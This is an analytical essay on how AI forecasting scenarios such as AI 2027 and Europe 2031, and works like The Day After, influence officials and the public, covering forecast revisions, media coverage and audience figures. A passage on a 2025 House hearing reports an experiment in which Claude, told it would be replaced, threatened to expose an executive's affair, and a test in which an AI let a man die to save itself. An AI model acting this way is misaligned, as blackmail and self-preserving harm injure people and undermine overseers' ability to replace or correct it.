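The White House adviser was Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy. According to Marcus, Krishnan noticed the change and was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The words are Marcus's, and he had been attacking the scenario since it came out, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from Krishnan would be. It suggests that Krishnan knew about the scenario and the revision, but it doesn't show whether he had ever believed the forecast or let it affect his work. He may have been angry because he thought his colleagues had been misled.

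### How the newspapers told it

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

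AI Futures Project replied to similar articles in The Guardian (under almost the same headline), The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several also compared the old most likely year (the mode) with a new result based on medians, which makes the change look bigger than it was. For example, if a forecaster's mode stays at 2027 and their median stays at 2029, a reporter who quotes the mode one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

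The new numbers were based on the assumptions of Lifland, who expected AI to take longer than Kokotajlo did. Visitors to the model's website could change the assumptions, but Lifland's were the default because he was the first author. The text beside the graphs explained this, but journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The project later made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default.

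Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year had moved less, to around 2028 or 2029. The forecast did move later, as newspapers reported, but by about half as much as they said.

Some of the coverage was careful. The Irish Examiner reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a later date. Inc, however, ran a headline saying Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but even in the race ending, nearly everyone survives until 2030.

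### Is the modal year a good defence?

The authors say in their defence that 2027 was always their modal year and that their medians were later. The record supports them in that they didn't invent this distinction after things went badly. *AI 2027* made it in its first footnote, and Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Readers could easily have missed this. AI 2027 has the year in its title and describes that year month by month, in the present tense, as though it were happening. Nearly everything except a footnote would naturally lead a reader to conclude that the authors thought all this would more likely than not happen in 2027. AI Futures Project concedes part of this, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

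Lifland told AXRP that the title "AI 2027" helped focus attention on AGI's arrival date, more than the team had expected. He was partly pleased, since he thinks many people rightly concluded that AGI could come soon. But some took 2027 as an exact prediction, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

The team considered other names and held a survey to choose one. Kokotajlo's favourite was *What 2027 Looks Like*, after his 2021 essay. Of his top three, he later thought only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been an improvement. That title doesn't name a year, but it wouldn't have been very accurate, because the scenario spends far more time on how superintelligence arrives than on what it looks like. Others have told him not to worry. They argue that nobody will hold the title against him if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027,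 and that if it isn't, naming the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have spared him criticism.

The modal-year defence therefore rebuts the charge of dishonesty but not that of poor communication. It is odd to name a forecast after the most likely year without giving that year's probability, which may be only 20%.

Their critics' case also has a weakness, since no event had yet contradicted the scenario's entries for 2027. Its superhuman coder isn't due until March of that year. In November 2025 the forecasters said they had changed their minds, and critics counted the change as a miss. Progress had been running behind the early entries, at roughly 65% of the predicted pace by the forecasters' own later count, which was a reason to expect a miss in 2027 but not yet a miss.

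### Moving the dates back again

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The reasons for the change included a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and results from newer models. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat greater confidence because of better evidence.

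If any official responded to these updates, the response was much less visible than the reaction in November. Krishnan soon left the government. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that he would go at the end of the month and had given no reason. The forecasters had moved about a year and a half closer to their original story, but anyone who had relied on the January headlines would still think they were moving away from it.

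The team had already lost some trust by repeatedly pushing back its forecast in 2025. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter wrote that the date moved every time the team discussed it, from 2027 to 2028 to 2029 to 2030. The reader respected the team's candour but had lost confidence that it could predict anything. Mowshowitz instead praised the team for showing far more "epistemic responsibility" than people usually do in such debates.

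If readers can guess which way a forecaster will move next, the forecaster should probably have moved already. But three delays in a row are weak evidence of a predictable pattern. If each revision were a coin toss, all three would be delays one time in eight. The pattern also disappears over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2050 in early 2020, Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and most of their revisions before publication brought the date closer. A sceptic can still object that dates which move by decades in either direction are poor guides to policy.

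Some delay is also built into the arithmetic. Take the forecaster in the earlier invented example, with chances of 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 8% for the years 2026 to 2030 and a median of 2029. Now suppose that 2026 and 2027 go by without AGI. The forecaster removes the 30% assigned to those years and rescales the remaining 70%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is now

(15 + 10 + 8) / 70 = 47%

The median is now later than 2030, even though the forecaster has learned only that two years passed without AGI arriving. This effect can explain only a little of what happened in 2025, when the team also found errors in its model. But it will continue until AGI arrives, and each honest revision will lead to another headline about a postponement.

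*AI 2027* got its worst press for revising its forecast promptly when the evidence changed. An author who never revised anything would have avoided this criticism until 2027. That is a bad incentive, because governments would presumably like forecasters to tell them promptly about such changes.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), an environmental book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is the longest-running example of this problem. It reported results from World3, a computer model of the world economy. Their team built the model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials.

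World3 simulates population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100, and each affects the others. Industrial growth, for example, helps farmers grow more food but uses up minerals. As the best deposits run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting what is left, so it has less to invest in growth. In the "standard run", where people carry on much as before, industrial output peaks in the first half of the 21st century and then collapses, and population falls later.

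*The Limits to Growth* presented about a dozen runs. In one with doubled resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In others, people limited population and industrial growth early enough to prevent collapse. It also warned that the graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year.

Many people nevertheless remember the book as a prediction that the world would run out of things before 2000. This comes largely from a table of minerals. If known reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, they will last

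ln(rs + 1) / r

years. For oil the authors used 31 years and growth of 3.9%, which gives about 20 years, and for gold the answer was nine. Critics later quoted these as failed forecasts that oil would run out by 1992 and gold by 1981. But the calculation covers only the reserves that companies had already found. The same table also showed what would happen if reserves were five times larger, in which case oil would last 50 years. The critics had turned a calculation about known reserves into a prediction about the planet.

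In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's model runs and found that the standard run matched best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The closest matches were a scenario with twice the resources and another with exceptionally fast technological progress. Growth stops fairly soon in both, followed by collapse in the first and a milder decline in the second.

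These comparisons refute the claim that events had disproved the book by 2000. The standard run contains no collapse before 2000, so the absence of one by then was not evidence for or against it. The comparisons also don't show that a collapse is coming. Before the turning point, the scenarios consist mostly of growth and look much alike, so a good match up to 2000, or even 2020, is weak evidence of which scenario the world is following. The best-fitting scenario also changed between the two studies. Some variables are hard to measure. Nobody knows the total stock of usable resources, for instance, and both researchers had to use stand-ins such as carbon dioxide for the model's "persistent pollution".

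Turner's correction appeared in an academic journal 36 years after *The Limits to Growth* came out. By then, a generation of readers had come to believe the book was wrong.

### Labels, branches and ranges

The easiest way for authors to try to protect themselves in advance is to say near the start that the text is a scenario and not a prediction, as Citrini Research did in its memo about 2028. This takes one sentence and probably puts off very few readers. But it protects authors only among people who see it, and headlines and screenshots usually leave it out. Citadel Securities still rebutted Citrini's memo with current data, much as it might have rebutted a forecast. Authors who turn out to be right can also hardly claim credit if they said they weren't predicting anything.

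Adding branches to a scenario takes more work, and it protects authors from being judged wrong only on the points where the branches differ. The second ending of *AI 2027* may have made the team look less certain that AI kills everyone, but it didn't make them look less certain about the date, because the story doesn't split until the autumn of 2027. To show uncertainty about the year, they would have needed a version in which progress was slower from the start, and Lifland has said that moving the plot by even a year would have been a lot of work.

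In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says that a full tree of scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty, and that his team was writing two more branches. He hoped other people would supply more, but the team's public contest for alternative scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. Readers may not remember a whole tree anyway. *The Limits to Growth* had a dozen runs, but the public remembered only one.

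A title could give a range of years instead of one, but an honest range would be very wide. Lifland told AXRP that he put about a 20% chance on an automated coder by the end of 2027, and about 75% by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. By his estimate, the title *AI 2028–2040* would therefore have only about a 55% chance of being right, and it would be less sharp than a single year.

| Device | What it protects | What it costs |
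|---|---|---|
| "Scenario, not prediction" | The authors' good faith, with people who read the preface | Little attention, but also the credit for being right |
| Several branches | Whatever the branches disagree about | A lot of work, and a longer story to remember |
| A range in the title | The date, if the range is wide enough | The memorable title and most of the urgency |

*AI 2027* could have put its odds on the front page as well as in a footnote, which would have been easier than any of these. The front page could have stated from the first day that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, but that they thought it would probably come later. An official who read only one paragraph would then have known roughly what the authors believed, and the title could have stayed. They added a notice about this only in November 2025.

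### "Science fiction" as an answer

Novelists are harder to prove wrong than forecasters, but their warnings are easier to dismiss. *Ghost Fleet* gave no date for its events, so there was no date to push back in 2025. But when an official who dislikes a novel's message calls it fiction, the novelist has no good reply, since the label is accurate.

Critics sometimes dismiss forecasts as fiction, too. Pierre Yared of the White House reportedly dismissed Citrini's memo as science fiction, and the Irish Examiner quotes Marcus calling various conclusions of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Critics can dismiss a dated scenario as a story before its date, then judge it as a prediction when the forecast slips. Marcus does both in the same article, where he repeats that the scenario was "a work of fiction" and then announces that it has missed its deadline.

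Critics who call a forecast science fiction sometimes also give an argument. In the Irish Examiner article, Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, says that the world is not science fiction, and adds that having a superintelligent military computer doesn't mean you can fit it into the strategic documents officials have written over the past 20 years. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, similarly expects the "enormous inertia in the real world" to delay any complete change in society. Unlike the dismissal "mumbo jumbo", these claims concern how fast institutions adapt, so the forecasters can answer them.

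Dates and numbers, such as the interception rate in *A House of Dynamite*, seem to make this kind of reply more likely, because an official can dispute a figure but not a general mood of dread. The details that could prove an author wrong also make the work harder to dismiss without discussing it. Lifland also acknowledged a drawback, telling AXRP that including strange events gives critics more ammunition.

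### Does a missed date discredit the next warning?

Jasmine Sun is sceptical of many of *AI 2027*'s predictions, but she infers from their dates that its authors really believe the scenario. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* she writes that dating a prediction takes "skin in the game", because people will mock the authors for whatever they get wrong. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, suggests that some experts don't write scenarios because nobody can criticise them later for thoughts they never put on paper. He expected the year 2027 to be "a mess", with some predictions right, some wrong, and a lot of people criticising the wrong ones.

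This is decent evidence of sincerity, but people can be sincere and wrong, as many who predicted the date of the world's end have been. The threat of ridicule is also a weaker test if the authors gain from the attention in the meantime. *AI 2027* got a bigger reception than its authors expected (Lifland put it at about the 90th percentile of what he had imagined), and the criticism in November didn't end the attention they received. Axios covered their next scenario before it was published.

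A more serious objection is that Sun's argument covers only the authors' own reputations, while a wrong forecast may also damage other people's. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, officials may become less willing to listen to anyone who warns about AI, including researchers who never gave a date or thought 2027 was far too early. Some people who worry about AI risk already fear this, because the best-known document on their side has a year in its title.

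Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI scenarios. The nearest evidence concerns weather warnings, where researchers can count both the false alarms and what happened next. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

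Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the same idea in the laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that sometimes warned of ice that never came. They followed the advice less when false alarms were much more common, but small differences in the rate had no clear effect. When they were shown the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more and did better at the task.

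Tornado warnings are frequent, and people learn within hours whether each one was right. A vice president may read only one AI scenario and wait years for the result, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. A researcher could test it more directly by giving congressional staff a new warning about AI, telling half of them about an earlier forecast that had missed its date, and comparing how seriously the two groups took the warning. Until someone does, the claim that *AI 2027* will discredit later warnings is plausible but unmeasured. The road-salting result suggests that forecasters could reduce the damage by including probabilities in their warnings.

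## Which form reaches more of the public?

Films still reach far more people than forecast-style scenarios do. *The Day After* had the largest audience of any work compared here. The American network ABC broadcast the film, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts its audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million.

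The *AI 2027* team reported that almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Far more people have seen *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video version by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is concerned about AI risk. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 8.9 million views by late December 2025, and Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, say the total had recently passed 10 million. Citrini's memo about 2028 also went viral, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, which gives no number.

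| Work | Reported audience | Date | Source | Time per person or visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | About 100 million people, or over 80 million | 20 November 1983 | Overpeck; Crossen and colleagues | Up to about 2 hours |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | About $170 million in US and Canadian ticket sales | From July 2023 | Published box-office totals | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes |
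| *AI 2027* website | Almost a million visitors | First weeks after 3 April 2025 | The team's own count | Under 3 minutes (an estimate for October 2025) |
| *AI 2027* video | 8.9 million views, later over 10 million | December 2025; March 2026 | 80,000 Hours; Messinger and Floyd | About 9 minutes |
| Citrini's memo | "Viral", with no count | February 2026 | Lichtenberg | Unknown |

### What the numbers count

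A broadcast audience figure is an estimate of how many people were watching. *The Day After* had a rating of 46, meaning that 46% of homes with a television were tuned to it. The United States had about 84 million such homes, so the film was on in nearly 39 million of them. That comes to about 100 million viewers if an average of 2.6 people watched in each home, and about 80 million if the average was 2.1.

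Box office figures measure revenue, so audience size has to be estimated from ticket prices. At an assumed $10 a ticket, *Dead Reckoning* sold about 17 million tickets in the United States and Canada, some of them to people who saw it twice.

A page visit requires much less commitment. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, put the average visit to the *AI 2027* site in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. The scenario is about 50 pages long. If reading it takes an hour, fewer than 5% of those visits can have been complete readings, because a higher share would have raised the average. At that rate, a million visits would include at most about 46,000 complete readings. The real number could be higher, since people also read the scenario over several visits or as a PDF, and the first visitors may have been keener than those in October.

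On average, people watched 29% of the video, so by the same reasoning at most 29% of views were complete (ignoring replays). That is still up to 2.6 million views, many times the number of people likely to have read the whole scenario.

A social-media impression is even weaker evidence of readership, since it usually means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. A person who scrolled past a screenshot of the 38% market crash in Citrini's memo would add an impression without having opened the memo.

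Hours watched are a fairer measure. People had watched 1.4 million hours of the video by the end of 2025. If most of the audience for *The Day After* stayed to the end, they watched between 160 and 200 million hours in one evening, more than 100 times as many.

### A nuclear war on a Sunday night

The ABC executive Brandon Stoddard wanted *The Day After* to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people rather than to a president in a bunker. For the first hour, farmers, doctors and airmen around Lawrence, Kansas, go about their lives while news reports describe a growing crisis with the Soviet Union. Then both sides launch missiles. The survivors spend the rest of the film looking for shelter, treatment and each other as radiation sickness sets in. A closing caption warns that a real attack would probably be worse.

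Stoddard called the film apolitical, and the filmmakers turned down help from the Defense Department because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Ronald Reagan a liar. Some of Reagan's appointees had been arguing that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. ABC's press materials listed the screenwriter's sources, including a congressional study of the effects of nuclear war, but viewers at home didn't see the list.

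Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, got early copies of the film and organised viewing parties. Conservatives attacked it before they had seen it. According to Overpeck, the controversy made the audience tens of millions larger than expected.

The White House prepared too, with a publicity plan set out in a memo of 9 November 1983, which Powell describes in a University of Chicago master's thesis. National Security Council staff would write talking points for Reagan's appointees and conservative columnists, a digest of his arms control policies for the press, and a guide to likely questions for military base commanders around the world.

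Straight after the film, ABC showed a live discussion on its programme *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, told viewers to look out of the window and see that their neighbourhood was still there. He then interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on this idea for decades. When Koppel asked what ordinary citizens could do, Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies.

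The panel included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, and the writer and Auschwitz survivor Elie Wiesel. Sagan said the reality would be worse than the film because of "nuclear winter", a collapse of the climate after the explosions. Kissinger asked, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" An audience member pointed out that everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze, since both countries would keep the weapons they had. Sagan replied that a freeze would be an excellent first step. The film recommended no policy, so Shultz and the panel were free to suggest their own.

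### What the polls found

Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after that evening's broadcast. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found that the film hadn't transformed people's views of nuclear war or weapons, or started a new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. *Time* magazine also reported a poll in which more people supported his nuclear policies after watching.

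By 1982, some polls already put support for a nuclear freeze at about 80%, so it had little room to grow. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people favoured a mutual freeze but did nothing beyond saying so. She saw no evidence that they expected their own actions to make a difference.

Many viewers also judged the film by what they already believed. *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* interviewed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear freeze debate. Both thought the film argued against deterrence, but the family in favour of a freeze welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people, while the other family called it propaganda.

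This is good evidence against a sudden change of opinion, but weaker evidence against a slow one. The "before" survey also came after weeks of publicity, which could already have changed some people's opinions. A later study that Overpeck cites found that the film made nuclear war seem a more important issue to many viewers but didn't change which policies they supported. Both campaigners and a president can use that kind of attention.

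ABC's later miniseries *Amerika* (1987), about the United States under Soviet control, had the opposite politics but did no better at changing opinions. The conservative think tank EPPC (1987) reported that 80% of people surveyed before the series said Americans took their freedoms for granted, and 78% said so afterwards.

### Did it change Reagan?

Reagan watched *The Day After* on tape at Camp David nearly six weeks before the public could see it. In his diary for 10 October (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti nukes", and his own reaction was that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

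On 18 November, two days before *The Day After* was broadcast, Reagan described it as "anti-nuke" propaganda. He wrote that his administration would "take it over" and say it showed why they had to continue with their policies. On the day of the broadcast, he recorded watching an Errol Flynn film in the afternoon but didn't mention *The Day After*.

Some writers nevertheless credit the film with helping to ease Cold War tensions. In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) connects it to what historians call "Reagan's reversal", his turn from confrontation with the Soviet Union towards negotiation, and says it made the world safer for a time. In *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, Lowry says it "almost surely" helped to hasten the end of the Cold War. The timing is consistent with these claims. After the film aired, Reagan publicly called for a better working relationship with Moscow in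 January 1984, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles.

Overpeck found that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new Pershing II missiles in Europe, and he sped up the missile defence research he had announced eight months before the broadcast. Both decisions fit the conclusion he wrote in his diary after seeing the film.

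A military briefing is a rival explanation for the reversal. On 18 November, the defence secretary and General Vessey briefed Reagan on the American plan for a nuclear attack, and he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". In the same diary entry, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. Seeing Lawrence destroyed on screen may have made him take this fear more seriously, but he didn't connect the two, and his only comment on the film that day was about how to use it.

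Reagan's diary shows that *The Day After* reached level 1 on the scale of influence, and it arguably reached level 2, because he commented on it publicly after the broadcast. The publicity plan could count as level 4, since officials did work because of the film, but only to defend a policy they already had. The evidence for level 5 is mostly the order of events.

### Reaching people who never read the scenario

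*AI 2027* reaches much of its audience through other people's versions of it. Its front page has a "Watch" button that leads to the 80,000 Hours video. Its authors also gave interviews to the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose episode had 166,000 views within weeks. 80,000 Hours played the audio of its video, which summarizes the scenario, before its own podcast interview with Kokotajlo, one of the authors.

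The video team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The video took about nine weeks to make and cost around $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. 80,000 Hours credits the video's success partly to its cinematic look and its presenter, the former actor Aric Floyd, and partly to the story itself. Other channels, including the BBC World Service, did unusually well with the same scenario. The team's next video, about Grok's "MechaHitler" incident, had 2.7 million views by the same date, but it had been online for three months less, so the comparison somewhat favors the scenario.

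The video version of *AI 2027* drops the footnotes, so viewers can't click through to see whether a claim rests on a benchmark, a calculation or a guess. The video's makers list "credibility signals", such as citing serious researchers, among the reasons it did well. The video therefore keeps some of the authority that the research gave *AI 2027* but makes that research harder to check.

Date ranges are lost nearly as easily, because a story has to happen on some date. Even Kokotajlo left them out when he briefly summarised *AI 2027* for Lawfare in August 2026. He said that companies automate AI research in 2027, and called the story his team's best guess. He mentioned uncertainty about the year only later, while explaining why *AI 2040* uses a different one. Some critics of the video also complain that it doesn't make clear enough how much the dates depend on the authors' judgement.

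The alternative ending of *AI 2027* survives in retellings better than one might expect. BriefRead's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a short written summary of the video, describes both the takeover and the safer future. But the average view of the video lasts about nine minutes out of more than thirty, which means many viewers leave before either ending. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's listeners that *AI 2027* "doesn't end very well", which is true of only one of its two endings.

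Citrini's memo could easily lose its "scenario" label. Lichtenberg warns that it risked being taken as fact as investors shared it on their phones. Yet his own article's headline refers to "fake news", an odd description of a memo that said it wasn't a prediction.

### From the public to officials

A popular work could influence officials by worrying voters, who then put pressure on their representatives. The best test of this is the television film *The Day After*, and the result is discouraging. Voters' fear of nuclear war had already helped persuade the House of Representatives to pass a freeze resolution in May 1983, six months before the broadcast. Campaigners had built their movement without the film, which didn't noticeably enlarge it.

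For AI, the evidence is thinner. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. General polls about fear of AI can't isolate the effect of one work, because people also hear about AI from their employers, the news and the chatbots they use. Pollsters could instead ask whether people had seen a particular work, and compare their answers before and after seeing it. Nobody seems to have published such a poll for *AI 2027* or a recent AI film.

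The cases suggest more strongly that these works influence officials who watch or read them than that they influence officials through a mass audience. Reagan saw *WarGames* the day after it opened and *The Day After* before it was broadcast, so neither film needed a mass audience to affect him. Vance said he had read the *AI 2027* paper. Someone who interviews "important people" told the video team that *AI 2027* was the one thing that had cut through, but the remark is anonymous and second-hand, and it doesn't identify any officials.

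Fame may still help a work reach the right person. Vance identified the paper by its author's appearance on Douthat's podcast, so he may have heard of it through publicity. A large audience can also make officials respond, as Shultz did on ABC, but they will usually defend their existing policies.

Suppose a writer wants to reach 300 particular officials whose viewing habits match the public's. *The Day After* reached about 43% of Americans, based on the population of 234 million given in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), which would be about 129 of the 300. Even if all 10 million views of the *AI 2027* video came from different Americans, that would be about 3% of the population, or nine officials. Officials who work on AI are more likely than most people to watch a video about it, but the writer could send the scenario to all 300 and offer to answer questions. Mass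 reach would mainly give the officials another reason to open the scenario, because their staff, their families or a journalist might already have mentioned it.

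## Which form suits which reader in government?

A writer who can reach officials directly still has to choose what to send them. A prime minister might spend ten minutes on a document, while an intelligence analyst might spend a week on it and then have to defend every number. Nobody seems to have given the same group of officials a film, a novel and a forecast and compared what they did next, so advice about what to send relies on individual cases and a fair amount of guesswork.

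### Heads of government and ministers

Films suit leaders, who have very little time to read, have to defend decisions in public, and can usually leave the numbers to their staff. Leaders can also get almost any question looked into by asking it. Reagan's question about *WarGames* is still the best-documented case of a film prompting one, although Vice President Vance did read *AI 2027*, a long written scenario.

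*WarGames* was useful partly because it raised a factual question, whether outsiders could get into military computers, that General Vessey could answer within a week. If a president watched *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humanity in a simulated world, and asked whether that could happen, officials could not settle the question that quickly. A writer aiming at a leader should probably choose a plot that raises a question the leader's staff can investigate, and have a short, sourced memo ready for them.

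The other evidence about leaders is thin. In *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, Hsu quotes P. W. Singer as saying that "the president himself" asked Tom Clancy to come in and discuss certain issues. Singer had just co-written a novel inspired by Clancy's, so he had a reason to like this story. He also didn't say what came of the conversation.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing transcript *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) includes a similar story about Xi Jinping from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall remembered watching Xi's 2018 New Year speech and seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind him. He took this as a very clear sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. They were, but they had already published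 a national AI plan the previous summer, and the book's appearance on camera is better evidence that Xi wanted to be seen reading it than that he had read it.

### Legislators and their staff

Legislators have to find votes for a bill and explain it to constituents, and their staff have to write it. The same hearing, on 25 June 2025, is an example of how they use fiction. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with posters and videos. He showed a woman who could speak again thanks to AI and a brain implant, then a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and finally a battle scene from *The Matrix*.

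He told the audience they had just seen the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army, and that this "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". He then said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and comply with the laws that apply to humans.

This is level 2 on the scale of influence, because Krishnamoorthi cited *The Matrix* to support a point. He was already working on the bill, so the citation isn't evidence that the film gave him the idea. The clip doesn't seem to have influenced his colleagues much either, since nobody else mentioned the film in the 100-minute hearing. Beall did refer to another of Krishnamoorthi's exhibits, a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI.

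Nobody mentioned *AI 2027* or any other scenario document in the spoken record, but some of the ideas raised were very close to those in *AI 2027*. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research and development, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and Beall called an AI that can build its own successors a "very clear red line". Moran didn't say where he got the idea, which could have come from a scenario, a briefing or an AI company.

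Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee he thought companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. When Representative Ro Khanna asked by when the government needed safety tests for such systems, Clark counted back from that date and said ideally within a year. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that forecast dates help legislators set deadlines.

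The invented story that drew the most interest from members at the hearing came from an experiment. Anthropic had given its AI, Claude, a job at a fictional company and let it read emails saying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Clark described the experiment, Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried, and Krishnamoorthi brought up a related test in which an AI let a man die to save itself. Because the AI's behaviour in these fictional plots was real, members could ask an expert about it in a way they couldn't with *The Matrix*.

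The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to review cybersecurity, also included useful fiction in its 2020 report to Congress. The 182-page report opens with "A Warning From Tomorrow", a short story about a congressional staffer who has to draft legislation after cyberattacks on Washington. Cole and Singer explain in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* that the commission was afraid people would ignore its report, and that the story was meant to put its target readers in their own nightmare.

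Congress adopted many of the commission's recommendations within a year, including a new national cyber director. Several of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress who could put the recommendations into bills themselves. The story may have helped get the report read, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the commissioners.

### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, published on 11 June 2026, a year after the House hearing, gave European officials a scenario about themselves. A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it, mostly in their free time. They credit the journalist Tom Chivers with turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story", and call *AI 2027* a major inspiration. The Arq Foundation, an AI think tank where two of them work, paid for things like the website and translation. They report no funding from the AI industry and no profit motive,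 although some have invested in European AI companies.

The story is almost 20,000 words long and follows two Europeans from January 2025 to March 2031, with an epilogue in 2034. One goes to Silicon Valley and builds a very successful start-up. The other works on AI policy at the European Commission, where she can't get her superiors to take the subject seriously.

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) lists the main events by year:

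| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2027 | A powerful open-source model sets off a wave of ransomware, and organisations that switched to weaker European AI suffer most |
| 2028 | Washington forces the Dutch to cut exports to China by ASML, which makes machines for producing chips |
| 2029 | Computing power runs short, and the US rations access to the best AI by country, with most of Europe in the second tier |
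| 2030 | The leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories |
| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML |

The authors' underlying argument is that Europe has little to bargain with when access becomes scarce, because by their figures it has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States has about 80%. Their first recommendation is to build tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe very quickly, with American partners but under European jurisdiction. They also want a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and labour laws like Denmark's, which make it easier to dismiss workers but support and retrain them.

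The story is "not meant to be a prediction", its writers say, and the exact dates aren't the point. But they think this kind of future is plausible enough to take very seriously, and say they don't want to hide from criticism behind fiction. So it is a forecast-style scenario, though closer to a novel than *AI 2027* is. It uses characters because the writers wanted readers to feel the effects of AI "in your bones".

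The Trump administration then gave the scenario extraordinary publicity by ordering Anthropic to block foreign access to its new Fable model. The order came one day after the scenario's publication according to ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026), and two days after according to Schaefer's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026). Schaefer points out that in the scenario, the US doesn't block frontier models from Europe until 2029. Supporters can fairly say that the scenario identified the danger, but the mechanism was different. In the story, Washington rations AI because computing power is scarce, and some foreign countries get more than others, whereas the real order shut foreigners out of one model.

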